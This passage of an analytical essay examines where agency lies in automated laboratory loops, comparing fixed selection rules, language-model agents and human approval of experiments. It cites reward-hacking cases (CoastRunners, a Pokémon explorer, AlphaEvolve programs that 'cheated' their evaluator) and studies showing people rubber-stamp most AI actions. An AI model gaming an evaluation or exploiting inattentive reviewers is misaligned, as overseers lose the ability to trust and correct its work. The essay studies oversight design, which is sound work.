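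Jørgensen and colleagues' proof assumes that the critic is correct about both actions, which matters a great deal in a laboratory. The critic's objective penalises errors only on the action taken, so without this assumption the critic can badly underrate an untried recipe and go uncorrected. Suppose it predicts 0.20 for the magnesium recipe. The pair then keeps running the standard recipe, for which the prediction of 0.34 is accurate, and neither service's objective favours a change. Real surrogate models become accurate about untried recipes only through exploration, so a pair that never explores is at best a poor maximiser of the real outcome.

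The actor and the critic form one agent despite having different goals, but sharing a goal is not enough to make two services one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff: 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. The two agents could be design and analysis services that must use the same measurement protocol, where 0 is the old protocol and 1 is the new one. If both use the old protocol, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay with it indefinitely. A single agent in charge of both would switch both, so the single-agent model makes a wrong prediction and the pair is not a collective agent. If each service instead chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, both switch, and the pair does count as a collective agent. Services built on copies of one language model may be better at anticipating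 each other in this way.

When a human and a robot share a utility function, Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent, a result the researchers regard as a mistake. The procedure would be a poor way to identify the agents in a laboratory where a person and several services all work to increase yield.

A model that treats a group as a single agent can also fit it only roughly. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries and 1,000 citizens who vote on pollution. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether a model that treated each country as one agent could predict the new pollution levels. When each country followed its median vote, the model's error was 89% lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9% worse than the baseline. This is a toy simulation, but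 it suggests that how closely a group behaves like one agent depends partly on how it makes its choices. In a split loop, that choice happens at the selection step.

### Ruling a collective agent out

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a reassuring result, their Proposition 16. It applies when the simple model passes the comparison in step 4 and every intervention in the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed one. Under those circumstances, a part of the simple model is not a non-trivial agent if both of these conditions hold:

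1. The translation of that part's inputs loses no information, so that inputs which differ in the detailed model still differ in the simple one.
2. The underlying mechanisms that make up the part are independent, meaning that each stays the same whatever happens to the mechanisms elsewhere.

The proof compares any two situations in the simple model through their counterparts in the detailed one. The underlying mechanisms never respond to anything elsewhere, so they treat the same inputs in the same way in both. The translation keeps those inputs distinct, so the simple model must show the same constant response. A part that always responds in the same way to the same inputs is not a non-trivial agent.

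The condition about lost information is easy to overlook. The upper-confidence rule ranked recipe B, with a predicted yield of 17 ± 5, above recipe A, with a predicted yield of 20 ± 1. If B's uncertainty falls to 1, the same rule ranks A first. If the simple model records only the predicted yields, its inputs are 20 and 17 in both cases but the choice differs, so the rule looks like an agent whose preferences changed even though the rule stayed the same.

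The proposition applies to only part of a laboratory. Its independence condition fails for any analysis service that refits its surrogate model, because a change in the chemistry changes how that service predicts. It fails for the critic for the same reason. When a condition fails, the proposition does not show whether the part is an agent. The proposition also deals with only one part of the simple model at a time. Showing that a fixed rule at the selection step never responds to anything would show that the rule is not an agent, but it would not show the same for a larger part that combines the rule with a surrogate model that learns.

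Every service in a loop may be fixed during one round, with the surrogate changing only between rounds. A model of one round might then satisfy both conditions, but a model of the whole campaign, with its rounds merged as in the bandit example, would not. Jørgensen and colleagues also model parts whose behaviour has settled into a mutually consistent pattern, and they acknowledge that their models do not naturally describe the learning that leads there. A campaign of ten rounds is mostly learning and may well end before the services settle into such a pattern.

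### Where agency sits

Textbooks already build agents from two parts. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, an agent must act on observations that only hint at the true state of the world. *State Uncertainty* gives the common approach, which is to infer a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and then apply a policy that maps beliefs to actions. According to *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques*, keeping such a belief is the optimal approach when the agent has a correct model of its environment, though the calculation is often too long to carry out. In symbols,

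$$b_t = \mathrm{SE}(b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(b_t)$$

The state estimator $\mathrm{SE}$ combines the old belief $b_{t-1}$, the last action $a_{t-1}$ and the new observation $o_t$ into a new belief, and the policy $\pi$ turns that belief into the next action. People still regard the whole as an agent, even though the estimator does not rank outcomes and the policy has no information about the world beyond the belief it receives.

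In a split loop, the analysis service and the surrogate model act as the estimator, and the design service and the selection step act as the policy. A laboratory could buy these two halves from different companies and run them in different buildings, but once connected they would still form the textbook agent. Separation alone therefore cannot show that agency has been removed rather than moved elsewhere.

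In an experimental loop, agency lies in the parts where a change would alter which experiments get run. Taken literally, this is too broad, because an empty reagent bottle also alters which experiments get run. Kenton and colleagues raise a similar objection to Flint's earlier idea that one can redirect an optimising system by changing the right part of it, since changing almost any part changes the outcome.

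A workable version of the test compares only replacements that do a part's stated task equally well. If a laboratory swaps one accurate pipetting robot for another, the campaign runs the same recipes, so none of the agency is in execution. If it swaps the design service for another that also returns 102 sensible recipes, the campaign may explore a different region of the search space, in which case some of the agency is in design. The laboratory can make the same comparison for the analysis service, the selection step and the people who set the campaign limits. These swaps can show where agency is, but not whether there is any, since replacing one roll of a die with another would also change the experiments.

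To tell whether a set of services counts as an agent, the adaptation test has to be applied to the whole loop. If the chemistry changes and the later experiments do not adapt, the split has removed the agency and most of the benefit of a closed loop. If they do adapt, and replacing a single optimizer is no longer the swap that matters, the split has moved the agency, possibly to more than one place. In the campaign to raise messenger RNA yields, some of the agency lay with the researchers who raised the limits on NTPs. Equally competent colleagues might have ended the campaign instead of running the next plate.

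## Letting a fixed rule choose the next experiment

A fixed selection rule is code that people write before a campaign and leave unchanged until it ends. The experiments it picks can still depend heavily on the results, and that dependence matters more for agency than whether anyone edits the code during the campaign.

### From a list to a rule that changes between campaigns

The least responsive rule is a list of experiments that people decide in advance and robots work through regardless of the results. The simplest list is a grid, which contains every combination of evenly spaced values for each ingredient. Latin hypercube sampling also covers the whole range evenly, but adds some randomness and works with any number of experiments. In a perovskite solar cell laboratory described by Adesiji and colleagues, an adaptive rule found four times as many high-performing films within 85 process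 conditions as a Latin hypercube did. A list is also awkward to stop early, because the completed experiments cover the ranges unevenly.

A threshold rule responds to results only by grading them. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory at the University of Liverpool that uses such a rule. Robots carry samples from an automated synthesis machine to a mass spectrometer, which helps identify molecules by their mass, and a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which gives information about their structure. The rule grades each reaction pass or fail on each instrument, and only reactions that pass both go forward. Chemists set the criteria before the work began and did not adjust them for individual reactions.

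In one run the laboratory attempted six related compounds, and five passed. Following the rule, it made larger batches of those five, checked that they matched the small ones, and used all five in two further kinds of reaction. This took almost four days, during which people only restocked chemicals and supplies.

Another run searched for molecules that assemble themselves into hosts, structures that can hold a smaller guest molecule. Such reactions can give many different products, so the chemists calculated 1,110 possible mass readings for plausible structures in advance. To pass, a sample had to show at least two of the readings expected for one structure, and an NMR spectrum simple enough to suggest a single symmetric product. Two of 18 combinations passed. Following the rule, the system repeated each of them six times and then tested the products with six possible guests. Three of the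 guests bound to one of the hosts.

Dai and colleagues' system is a closed loop in the broad sense that earlier results determine which reactions run next, although its screening stage is just a list of combinations that the chemists had chosen. They do not call it a closed loop because it does not optimise anything. The decision module of Synbot, the robot in *AI-driven robotic chemist for autonomous synthesis of organic molecules* (2023), has a few more possible outcomes. It can let a reaction continue, withdraw that recipe and try another, or abandon every recipe on the same synthetic path.

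An acquisition function takes into account both the size of each result and the remaining uncertainty. The Liverpool group used a Bayesian method to choose samples for an earlier mobile robot, which ran almost 700 catalysis experiments in eight days, according to the University of Liverpool's *AI-driven mobile robots team up to tackle chemical synthesis*.

A fixed rule is most responsive when the laboratory refits it between campaigns. Its settings stay the same during a campaign, and the results then help determine the settings for the next one. Adesiji and colleagues report that researchers often tune their algorithms by replaying tables of old experiments. One group replayed data on 2,121 catalyst compositions, partly to see how the balance between exploration and exploitation affected the search.

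Software can also do some of the refitting. In the *Peer Review File* for their paper, Dai and colleagues cite a molecule-discovery platform built by Koscher and colleagues. Part of the work people did to set it up was defining and automating a strategy for retraining the models. The example is close but inexact, because the platform retrains the models that make the predictions, not the formula that scores their predictions.

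### Three recipes

Suppose a surrogate model predicts a yield of 10 for recipe A, 9 for recipe B and 6 for recipe C, with uncertainties of 1, 4 and 2. A rule that adds the prediction to the uncertainty picks B. Suppose also that one run of B replaces its predicted yield with the measured one, cuts its uncertainty to 1, and leaves A and C as they were. (A real surrogate model would also revise its predictions for recipes similar to B.)

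| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any run | 11 | 13 | 8 | B |
| After B yields 5 | 11 | 6 | 8 | A |
| After B yields 14 | 11 | 15 | 8 | B again |

The code did not change between these rows. The rule stays with B after any yield above 10 and switches to A after any yield below 10.

With the list "B, A, C", the loop would run A next in either case. A threshold rule could be "repeat any recipe that yields at least 12, otherwise move down the list". After a yield of 5 or 14, this rule would make the same choice as the acquisition function. After an 11, it would move on to A, while the acquisition function would repeat B. The threshold rule also leads to the same choice after a yield of 12 as after a yield of 40.

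Refitting changes the formula itself. Suppose uncertain recipes did worse than expected throughout one campaign, so the laboratory cuts the weight on uncertainty from 1 to ¼ before the next. If the new campaign starts from the original predictions, A scores 10.25 and B scores 10, so the formula selects A first. The two recipes tie at a weight of ⅓, and the first choice switches from B to A below that.

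### Applying the tests for agency

A list fails the adaptation test that Kenton and colleagues propose, because the robots would run the same recipes in the same order even if a new lysate swapped the best and worst recipes. The people who wrote the list might well have written a different one if they had known about the lysate, so any goal-directedness in the list comes from them, as a thermostat's comes from its designers.

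Whether the threshold rule gives the system agency is harder to judge. One referee of the Liverpool paper objected that the system could not adapt to changes in chemistry or objectives unless the operator redefined the rules. Dai and colleagues replied that, by definitions already used in their field, feedback and adaptive decisions give a system agency over the manner of its actions. Both positions have some merit. If different reactions had worked, the laboratory would have taken different ones forward, but the rule does not learn to predict which reactions will work and cannot improve its own criteria. Of the three conditions that Miehling and colleagues set for functional agency, it therefore lacks a learned representation of how actions relate to outcomes and has very little capacity to adapt.

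An acquisition function alone is no more of an agent than the list. It always returns the same recipe for the same predictions and uncertainties. In Jørgensen and colleagues' terms, it has an independent mechanism, which is one of the conditions under which their Proposition 16 rules out non-trivial agency. But the function is never used alone, and together with a surrogate model that learns, it meets all three of Miehling and colleagues' conditions.

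Refitting a rule over several campaigns makes even its formula depend on the experimental results, because those results now affect the weights. As with a trained policy, a test for agency has to include the process that set the weights. If a chemist refits the rule, part of the agency lies with the chemist. If software refits it on a schedule, the refitting forms a slower loop around the experimental one, and neither loop needs a person to choose anything.

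Whether an adaptive rule counts as an agent also depends on a modelling choice. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the value something takes on a particular occasion from the mechanism that produces such values. In their example of a mouse on ice, where the cheese is today is a value, and how often it is on the right is a mechanism. A system that reacts to a value is following its existing policy, but it is an agent if it changes that policy when a change in a mechanism gives its actions different effects.

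"Which recipe works" can be modelled either way. Neither group of researchers applies its test to a laboratory's acquisition function, so what follows is an inference from their definitions:

- If the whole campaign is one occasion, which recipe works is a value that the rule gradually observes. The policy is the complete plan: "run B, then run A if it yields 5, or B again if it yields 14". A change in the chemistry sends the campaign down a different branch of the plan, but the plan stays the same, so the rule is not an agent.
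- If each round is a separate occasion, which recipe works is the mechanism that connects recipes to yields. The policy for round two is "run A" under one chemistry and "run B" under the other. It has changed because the mechanism changed, so the rule, together with the surrogate model that supplies its predictions, is an agent.

The code, the robots and the yields are identical in both descriptions. Kenton and colleagues' own bandit example uses the second.

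The second description is more useful for judging safety, because the first doesn't distinguish an acquisition function from a thermostat. Both can be written down as fixed plans, but a thermostat cannot adjust to a miswired heater. If somebody swaps the labels on two reagent bottles before a campaign, an acquisition function will still tend towards whichever labelled mixture gives the higher yield. Its plan has so many branches that it can still work after changes nobody anticipated, which is much of why optimizers are both useful and worrying.

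A fixed rule for choosing the next experiment removes agency from the loop only if the rule ignores the results. A rule that sorts the results into a few grades greatly reduces the loop's agency. If the rule is an acquisition function, the split loop is about as much of an agent as a unified optimizer that uses the same function and data, since both would run the same experiments.

### Why a fixed rule may still be safer

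Even if the loop counts as an agent, one advantage of using a formula rather than a language model at the selection step is that people can read it. Dai and colleagues call their workflow fully traceable. In the search for hosts, for example, one sample passed the NMR test but failed the mass test because no reading matched a structure on the chemists' list. Anyone can look up why the rule rejected the reaction, and the chemists could go back to it because the laboratory also saves data from failures. They have still not worked out the product's full structure.

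An acquisition function is harder to audit than a threshold. Its formula may fit on one line, but it relies on predictions from a surrogate model, such as the ensemble of 25 models in the 2020 protein campaign, and nobody can read that model the way they can read the formula. An auditor can confirm that the rule picked the recipe with the highest score but may not be able to explain why it scored highest.

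A formula also ranks experiments only by the quantity it computes. One that adds predicted yield to uncertainty has no term for staying in operation, acquiring more robots or resisting an edit. A language model, by contrast, may have tendencies from its training that nobody in the laboratory chose or knows about. King makes a related point that people generally define both the problem and the measure of success for predictive models in science.

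Finally, the rule cannot add to its own options. Dai and colleagues told their referees that a chemical database lists 2.1 million compounds containing just one of their building blocks, but the rule in the search for hosts could choose only among the 18 combinations that the chemists had set up. This limit is a safeguard only while people control the list of options. If a language model writes new candidates every round, the list can grow even though the rule cannot add to it.

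However, software will maximise a bad formula as persistently as a good one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which AI systems met the stated objective but not its purpose. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, expecting it to learn to win races. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle for ever, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players. Reading the scoring rule would not have revealed the problem, which came from the rule combined with the layout of the course. Dharna and colleagues conclude that people have to examine the reward and the environment together. This weakens the argument for fixed rules based on their readability, because in a laboratory the environment is the chemistry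 that the campaign is trying to discover.

Another case is closer to an acquisition function. Peter Whidden, a programmer, trained an agent to play the game *Pokémon Red* and encouraged it to explore by rewarding it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent left the first room quickly, then stopped in a part of the starting town with animated water, flowers and moving characters. The animations kept producing new screens, which earned more reward than walking to the next town.

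An uncertainty bonus can fail in the same way. Suppose recipe B has an average yield of 9, but its measurements scatter so widely that the surrogate model's uncertainty stays at 4 however often the robots run B. B then scores 13 in every round, and the robots never run A, which is slightly better. A well-built surrogate model avoids this by separating the scatter of single measurements from the uncertainty about the average, which shrinks with repetition. But a person has to notice the problem and correct it, just as Whidden had to raise the threshold for what counted as new.

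Threshold rules can miss unexpected products. In the Liverpool laboratory, one product unexpectedly folded into a ring with the same molecular weight as the intended compound. By that stage the rule used only data from the mass spectrometer and its attached chromatograph, because the chemists expected the NMR spectra to be too crowded to use. Those measurements could not distinguish the two compounds, and a person found the ring by inspecting the NMR data afterwards. Dai and colleagues accept that rules written in advance reflect the expectations of the people who write them and may miss important reactions.

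These failures happened even though nothing was searching for a weakness in the rule. King observes that nature is honest, meaning that the physical world does not set out to deceive scientists. A fixed grid of recipes isn't designed to exploit the rule either, but a capable language model can choose proposals because they will score well.

In AlphaEvolve, a system for mathematical and computing problems, a language model keeps rewriting programs and a fixed evaluation function scores them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of its users, reports that programs often raised the score without making useful progress. The developers had listed the common tricks in a prompt for a critique agent, which was good at catching them before a run began, but others still emerged during the runs. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The users who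 succeeded typically launched a trial run, watched how it developed, and restarted it with a better statement of what they wanted. The evaluation function could stay fixed during each run because people revised it between runs.

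## Letting a person choose the next experiment

A person at the selection step can approve every experiment, every round, or only the campaign limits at the start, with each option leaving more of the choices to the software. In a protein campaign of ten rounds with 102 recipes each, the person would make 1,020 decisions, ten, or one.

| What the person approves | Decisions in the campaign | What the software still decides |
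|---|---|---|
| Each experiment | 1,020 | Which recipes to offer, in what order and with what explanation |
| Each round | 10 | The whole make-up of a plate, including how many of its recipes are exploratory |
| The campaign limits | 1 | Every recipe within the limits, which measurements to repeat, and whether to stop before the budget runs out |

The strict proposal needs a person at each experiment or each round. Google's laboratory prototype still has people in that role, according to a Chinese news report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026). Its AI designs molecules, has a liquid-handling robot test them, reads the results and revises the next round, but researchers review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot. In one screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system identified a molecule as an improvement, but a later test with controls showed that the molecule did not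 recognise its target. A researcher approving the next round before that test would have relied on the same mistaken result.

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) would hand this review to the AI agent. It observes that in self-driving laboratories a human still decides whether a proposed set of experiments is feasible, useful and informative. Two founders of Ginkgo, the company whose robots ran GPT-5's protein recipes, stress in Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that humans still have to supply the right questions and constraints. That would have people set the limits of a campaign instead of reviewing each set of experiments.

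### One approval in Toronto

In the dye-reaction laboratory that Liu and colleagues built in Toronto, a person approves each campaign once. The laboratory has three layers: a project room, an agent and laboratory services. Researchers and the agent share the project room, which shows their conversation, the experimental design, the results and a log. The agent is a language model with analysis tools that interprets results and proposes the next measurement. The laboratory services are ordinary software that checks each request and passes it to the instrument. The instrument separates a sample's components and helps identify them by mass. Each injection measures one sample.

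Before a campaign, the researcher explains its purpose, and the agent drafts the campaign limits. The researcher approves the draft once and separately switches on the agent's permission to act. The services then check each submission against the approved limits without asking anyone. The agent also proposed 24 reactions, testing six oxidants at four amounts each, plus four controls. Chemists reviewed the design and mixed the reactions by hand.

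When a result arrives, a background program starts a new turn, in which the agent re-reads the saved objective, results, notes and remaining budget. The loop can survive a restart because the agent does not rely on remembering the campaign. Each turn also opens with an instruction to analyse the new results and continue the campaign, so every call restores the goal, as Bengio and colleagues warned could happen. The saved notes let the language model write to its later self, although researchers can read the notes and the log of its actions.

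During the physical campaign the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

- three repeated an identical call;
- three asked for a well that was already in the queue;
- two tried to start a campaign that already existed;
- two clashed with another session on the instrument;
- one met a full queue;
- one tried to run an injection before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission to act.

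After the last of these, the agent posted its request in the project room and waited for the researcher. The count of 12 is weak evidence of how often the agent proposed bad experiments. It submitted only 31 injections in all, so most of the calls did something else, such as reading data. The checks also didn't evaluate the chemistry. Liu and colleagues point out that they control which actions reach the instrument without assessing whether an experiment is hazardous.

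In the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, the agent submitted 13 wells over 8 hours and 27 minutes, which shows how much work one approval can cover. But the researcher had already made the largest choice by asking for every well to be measured. That request came about 20 minutes after the researcher approved the campaign, and it raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The agent could still choose the order and the repeats, but it could not skip any wells.

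The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new budget was entered directly in the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. This caused no harm, and the agent used exactly 20 injections. But the approved limits restricted the agent much more than they restricted anyone who could edit the record.

### Replaying the plate

The researcher had asked for every well in the physical campaign, so it could not show how good the agent is at choosing wells. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the campaign with a simulator in place of the instrument. The simulator returned the stored measurement for a well only when the agent asked for that well. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections, repeating most budgets three times but running those of 20 and 28 only once each. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic.

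The agent never identified the best well in campaigns of one or two injections. It did so in two of the three campaigns with four injections, and in every campaign with eight or more. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With 12 or more injections, it also recovered the full ranking of the six oxidants. Its reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign in campaigns of 8 to 24 injections, which is modest when each injection takes 15 minutes.

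With a budget of 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the search became broader and slower. The agent worked through the wells in order and reached the best one only at injection 21, although it had been instructed to minimise injections. The delay was partly due to where the chemists had put the best well, which is 20th in reading order. A single run is weak evidence, but Liu and colleagues sensibly conclude that the budget affects how the agent searches as well as how many injections it can make, so a person should set it deliberately and specify whether speed or coverage matters more.

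Random order is a weak baseline because wells in the same row shared an oxidant, so a method could have beaten it by testing the neighbours of a well that gave a good result. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed schedule, a greedy rule or Bayesian optimization (which pairs a surrogate model with an acquisition function) could also have exploited such patterns, but they tested none of these. The study therefore shows that a language model can select measurements within limits, but gives no reason to prefer one to the fixed rules it would replace.

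It also covers only one reaction, one instrument and one model, with a single well for each condition. The agent had proposed the reactions beforehand, but during the campaign it chose only which of them to measure, and the results never led to a new reaction. Nobody used the emergency stop during the physical campaign, and Liu and colleagues have not yet tested a campaign in which an undesirable event pauses the work and calls in a person. This is a serious gap because their design removes people from routine decisions and relies on them to handle exceptional ones.

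### Three options out of ten thousand

A shortlist looks like a way to keep the choice with a person, but most of the choosing happens before the person sees it. Information theory can measure how much. One bit of selection halves the number of possibilities, so picking one recipe from 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Suppose the design service cuts the 10,000 to three and a chemist picks one of those:

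$$\underbrace{\log_2 \frac{10{,}000}{3}}_{\text{design service: } 11.7} + \underbrace{\log_2 3}_{\text{chemist: } 1.6} = \underbrace{\log_2 10{,}000}_{\text{total: } 13.3}$$

The chemist supplies about 12% of the information that selects the recipe, assuming that every recipe was equally likely to be chosen at the outset and that the chemist is equally likely to pick any of the three on the shortlist. If the service marks a favourite and the chemist picks it nine times in ten, splitting the remaining picks evenly between the other two, the chemist's average contribution drops from about 1.6 bits to about 0.6 bits.

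A person who only approves or rejects whole rounds has a much smaller share of the decision. Specifying one plate in the 2020 protein campaign means choosing 102 recipes from 4,194,304, which takes about 1,700 bits of information. A person who approves or rejects the finished plate contributes at most one bit.

A chemist can contribute more by setting limits on the campaign in advance than by picking from the final three recipes. Ruling out seven-eighths of the 10,000 recipes because they need a scarce ingredient supplies three bits of information, nearly twice as much as that pick. This is true only if the chemist sets the limits. If the software drafts them, as in Toronto, the chemist who approves the draft is again choosing from a very short list.

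Bits measure how far a choice narrows the possibilities, but not how important its consequences are. When a person refuses the one dangerous recipe on a list of three, that refusal may matter more than everything the design service did to produce the list. But the refusal helps only if the same service then produces a better list.

Smith and colleagues used a shortlist of new ingredients in their campaign with GPT-5. The model kept suggesting ingredients that the laboratory did not stock, so many that the researchers asked it to rank them. They then bought the ones they could find on the market. Much of the remaining selection therefore depended on what suppliers sold, and most of the enzymes on the list were dropped because the researchers could not buy them. Several of the new ingredients ended up in the best recipes, so the selection was useful even though the researchers had left most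 of it to GPT-5 and market availability.

People can regain some control over the selection by deciding how the software builds the list. After the fourth round, Smith and colleagues grouped the best recipes by composition, so that different kinds of mixture would be represented, and then used cost per gram to decide which to retest. Three recipes from different groups would give a chemist different directions to choose from, whereas the three highest-scoring recipes might be almost identical. A chemist can also add a recipe that the software never proposed.

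### How often people just approve

A chemist who never reads the shortlist contributes even less than these figures suggest. There is little evidence from laboratories on how often this happens. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* has one anecdote from Ginkgo, where the model specified a negative amount of water for some experiments. Technicians saw the problem but ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume, instead of sending the design back.

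The counts come from programmers who use AI coding agents, not from laboratories. Some of these tools ask for permission before each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. A high rate is partly expected because most of the commands are safe. To test whether people were reading the requests, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

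Anthropic had a commercial interest in these figures, which it published to justify replacing the requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, and might have taken more care on their own projects. Even so, the decline within a session is a bad sign for anyone planning to approve 1,020 recipes one at a time.

Users rejected proposals much more often when the tool presented a whole plan, turning down 39% of plans. Many of those rejections may have had nothing to do with danger, since people also reject a plan because they want something else. Such rejections are still useful in a laboratory, because the person choosing the next experiment is there to express those preferences.

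People seem to control individual actions less closely as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of the same tool let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom. The experienced users may be complacent, or they may have learned which tasks they can safely leave to the tool.

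Programmers also review finished work through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base that take effect only after someone accepts, or merges, them. This is closer to approving a plate of recipes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of the agent-written requests it examined, and that 54.9% of those accepted were merged without revision. Requests written by people needed revision about as often, so accepting a proposal unchanged does not by itself show that AI has made reviewers careless.

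Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, manually inspected 364 merged pull requests with human comments for signs of reviewers' influence. In 79.1%, no reviewer had visibly prompted a revision or edited the code. Reviewers had done one or the other in 15.4%, and the rest were unclear. Reviewers were visibly involved in 59% of the requests from the coding agent Copilot, but in under 1% of those from OpenAI Codex. Peralta and colleagues think projects' own habits partly explain the difference. When reviewers stepped in, they commonly dealt with missing tests, configuration or project conventions, and less often with what the code was meant to do.

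In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.63% of the agent-written requests that were reviewed had reviews only from AI agents, and 8.08% had reviews only from humans. The study cautions that people may inspect a change without leaving a comment, which is a problem for every count of this kind. If a change is merged without edits, it may be that nobody read it, or that somebody read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

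Some evidence also counts against a steady slide into routine approval. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written ones. But the paper cites a conflicting study in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. Its own results also depend on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. Agent-written code gets independent review more often than human-written code if that developer counts, and less often otherwise. A laboratory has the same problem when the chemist who launched a campaign also approves its experiments.

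### An accountable person or a formality

Many people who favor human selection would not mind that a loop with a person in it is still an agent, because they want the agency to belong to someone who can answer for it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes a loop in which scientists choose which experiments to pursue and AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues (2024), in *The future of self-driving laboratories*, likewise want to combine human intuition about hypotheses with the speed and precision of AI.

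Safety is a good reason to let a person choose the next experiment, whether or not people choose better than algorithms do. A chemist can object to an experiment for reasons that nobody wrote into the objective. The institution can later ask the chemist for those reasons, and can give the job to someone else. The robots also stop if the chemist does nothing.

The opposing view is that the person only appears to choose. *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article about coding agents, cites an earlier approval rate of 93% and calls the human in the loop "a formality that users power through". Such a formality may be worse than openly automatic selection. The record would show that a chemist chose each experiment, and the chemist would take the blame for bad ones that the design service had in effect chosen. Other people might also check the design service less carefully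 because they thought the chemist was checking it.

Replacing the person with an equally competent colleague would help show which view fits a given laboratory. If both would approve nearly everything, the experiments would hardly change, and the design service is choosing them, whoever signs. Replacing the Toronto researcher would probably have changed the experiments, because another chemist could easily have left the budget at 20 and let the agent decide which wells to skip. But the researcher affected the campaign through an instruction given after the approval, by a route that the approval system did not cover.

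The view that human approval is a formality is most convincing for single experiments in a fast campaign, where there are many decisions and nearly all are routine. It is less convincing for campaign limits, provided that the person writes them or seriously revises the software's draft. The coding evidence supports this distinction, since users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. A laboratory that wants its people to make real choices should therefore ask them for a few large decisions, even though this gives the software more freedom between them. Approving each experiment still makes sense where a single one could do serious harm, but the campaign has to be small enough for someone to read every proposal.

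To check whether its reviewers are paying attention, a laboratory can copy the coding study and occasionally add a plainly bad recipe to the list, with a block that keeps it from reaching the robots. It can then count how often the chemist catches these recipes.

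## What passes between the services, and what can be checked there

The information that the analysis service passes on limits how good the selection can be, whether a person, a formula or a language model makes it. The analysis service must pass on the whole belief state if the split is not to reduce performance: every prediction, its uncertainty, and how a result for one recipe would change the predictions for the others.

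Leaving out the uncertainties is enough to spoil a campaign. In the earlier example, recipes A, B and C had predicted yields of 10, 9 and 6 with uncertainties of 1, 4 and 2, and the rule chose B first. If the analysis service passes on only the predicted yields, the same rule chooses A. It keeps choosing A as long as A's measured yield stays above 9, so the robots never test B. Yet if each uncertainty is the standard deviation of a bell curve, there is about a 40% chance that B is the better recipe. The campaign would level off at a yield of about 10, and nothing in the records would look wrong, because the predictions were sound and the rule chose the highest score.

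Giving a separate uncertainty for each prediction can also be insufficient for choosing experiments. Suppose a fourth recipe, D, differs from B only by a trace of salt. D looks as promising as B, so a rule filling two wells might run both, although the second result would add almost nothing to the first. To avoid this, the rule must account for the correlation between the two predictions. The analysis service could send all the raw data instead, but then the design service would have to repeat the analysis.

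The design service needs only the belief state and the remaining budget to choose the next experiment. Two histories of experiments that lead to the same beliefs and leave the same budget should be followed by the same next experiment. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

### When a best estimate is enough

For some problems a single best estimate does the job. Take a heater that has to hold a reaction at a fixed temperature. Let $x_t$ be the distance from the target temperature, $u_t$ the change in heating and $y_t$ the thermometer reading:

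$$x_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + \beta u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

The disturbances $w_t$ and $v_t$ are random and follow bell curves (Gaussian noise). The aim is to keep the squares of $x_t$ and $u_t$ small on average. The best policy is then

$$u_t = -k_t\,\hat{x}_t$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the best estimate of $x_t$ from the readings so far, and $k_t$ is the same number that would be best with a perfect thermometer. Control engineers call this the separation principle. One team can build the estimator and another the controller without consulting each other, and the pair will do as well as any single design. The controller reacts to "two degrees too cold, give or take 0.1" exactly as it does to "two degrees too cold, give or take 1".

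The variance $p_t$ of the estimate's error shows why:

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{(\alpha^2 p_t + q)\,r}{\alpha^2 p_t + q + r}$$

Here $q$ and $r$ are the variances of $w_t$ and $v_t$. The heating $u_t$ does not appear, so the heater setting does not affect the accuracy of the next estimate, and there is no reason to choose a setting to get more information.

Experiments are different because people run them to learn something. An action can both steer a system and probe it, and the two aims can conflict. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control in 1960. Even controlling the heater is a dual control problem if nobody knows $\beta$, the effect of heating, because readings taken with the heater off contain no information about it.

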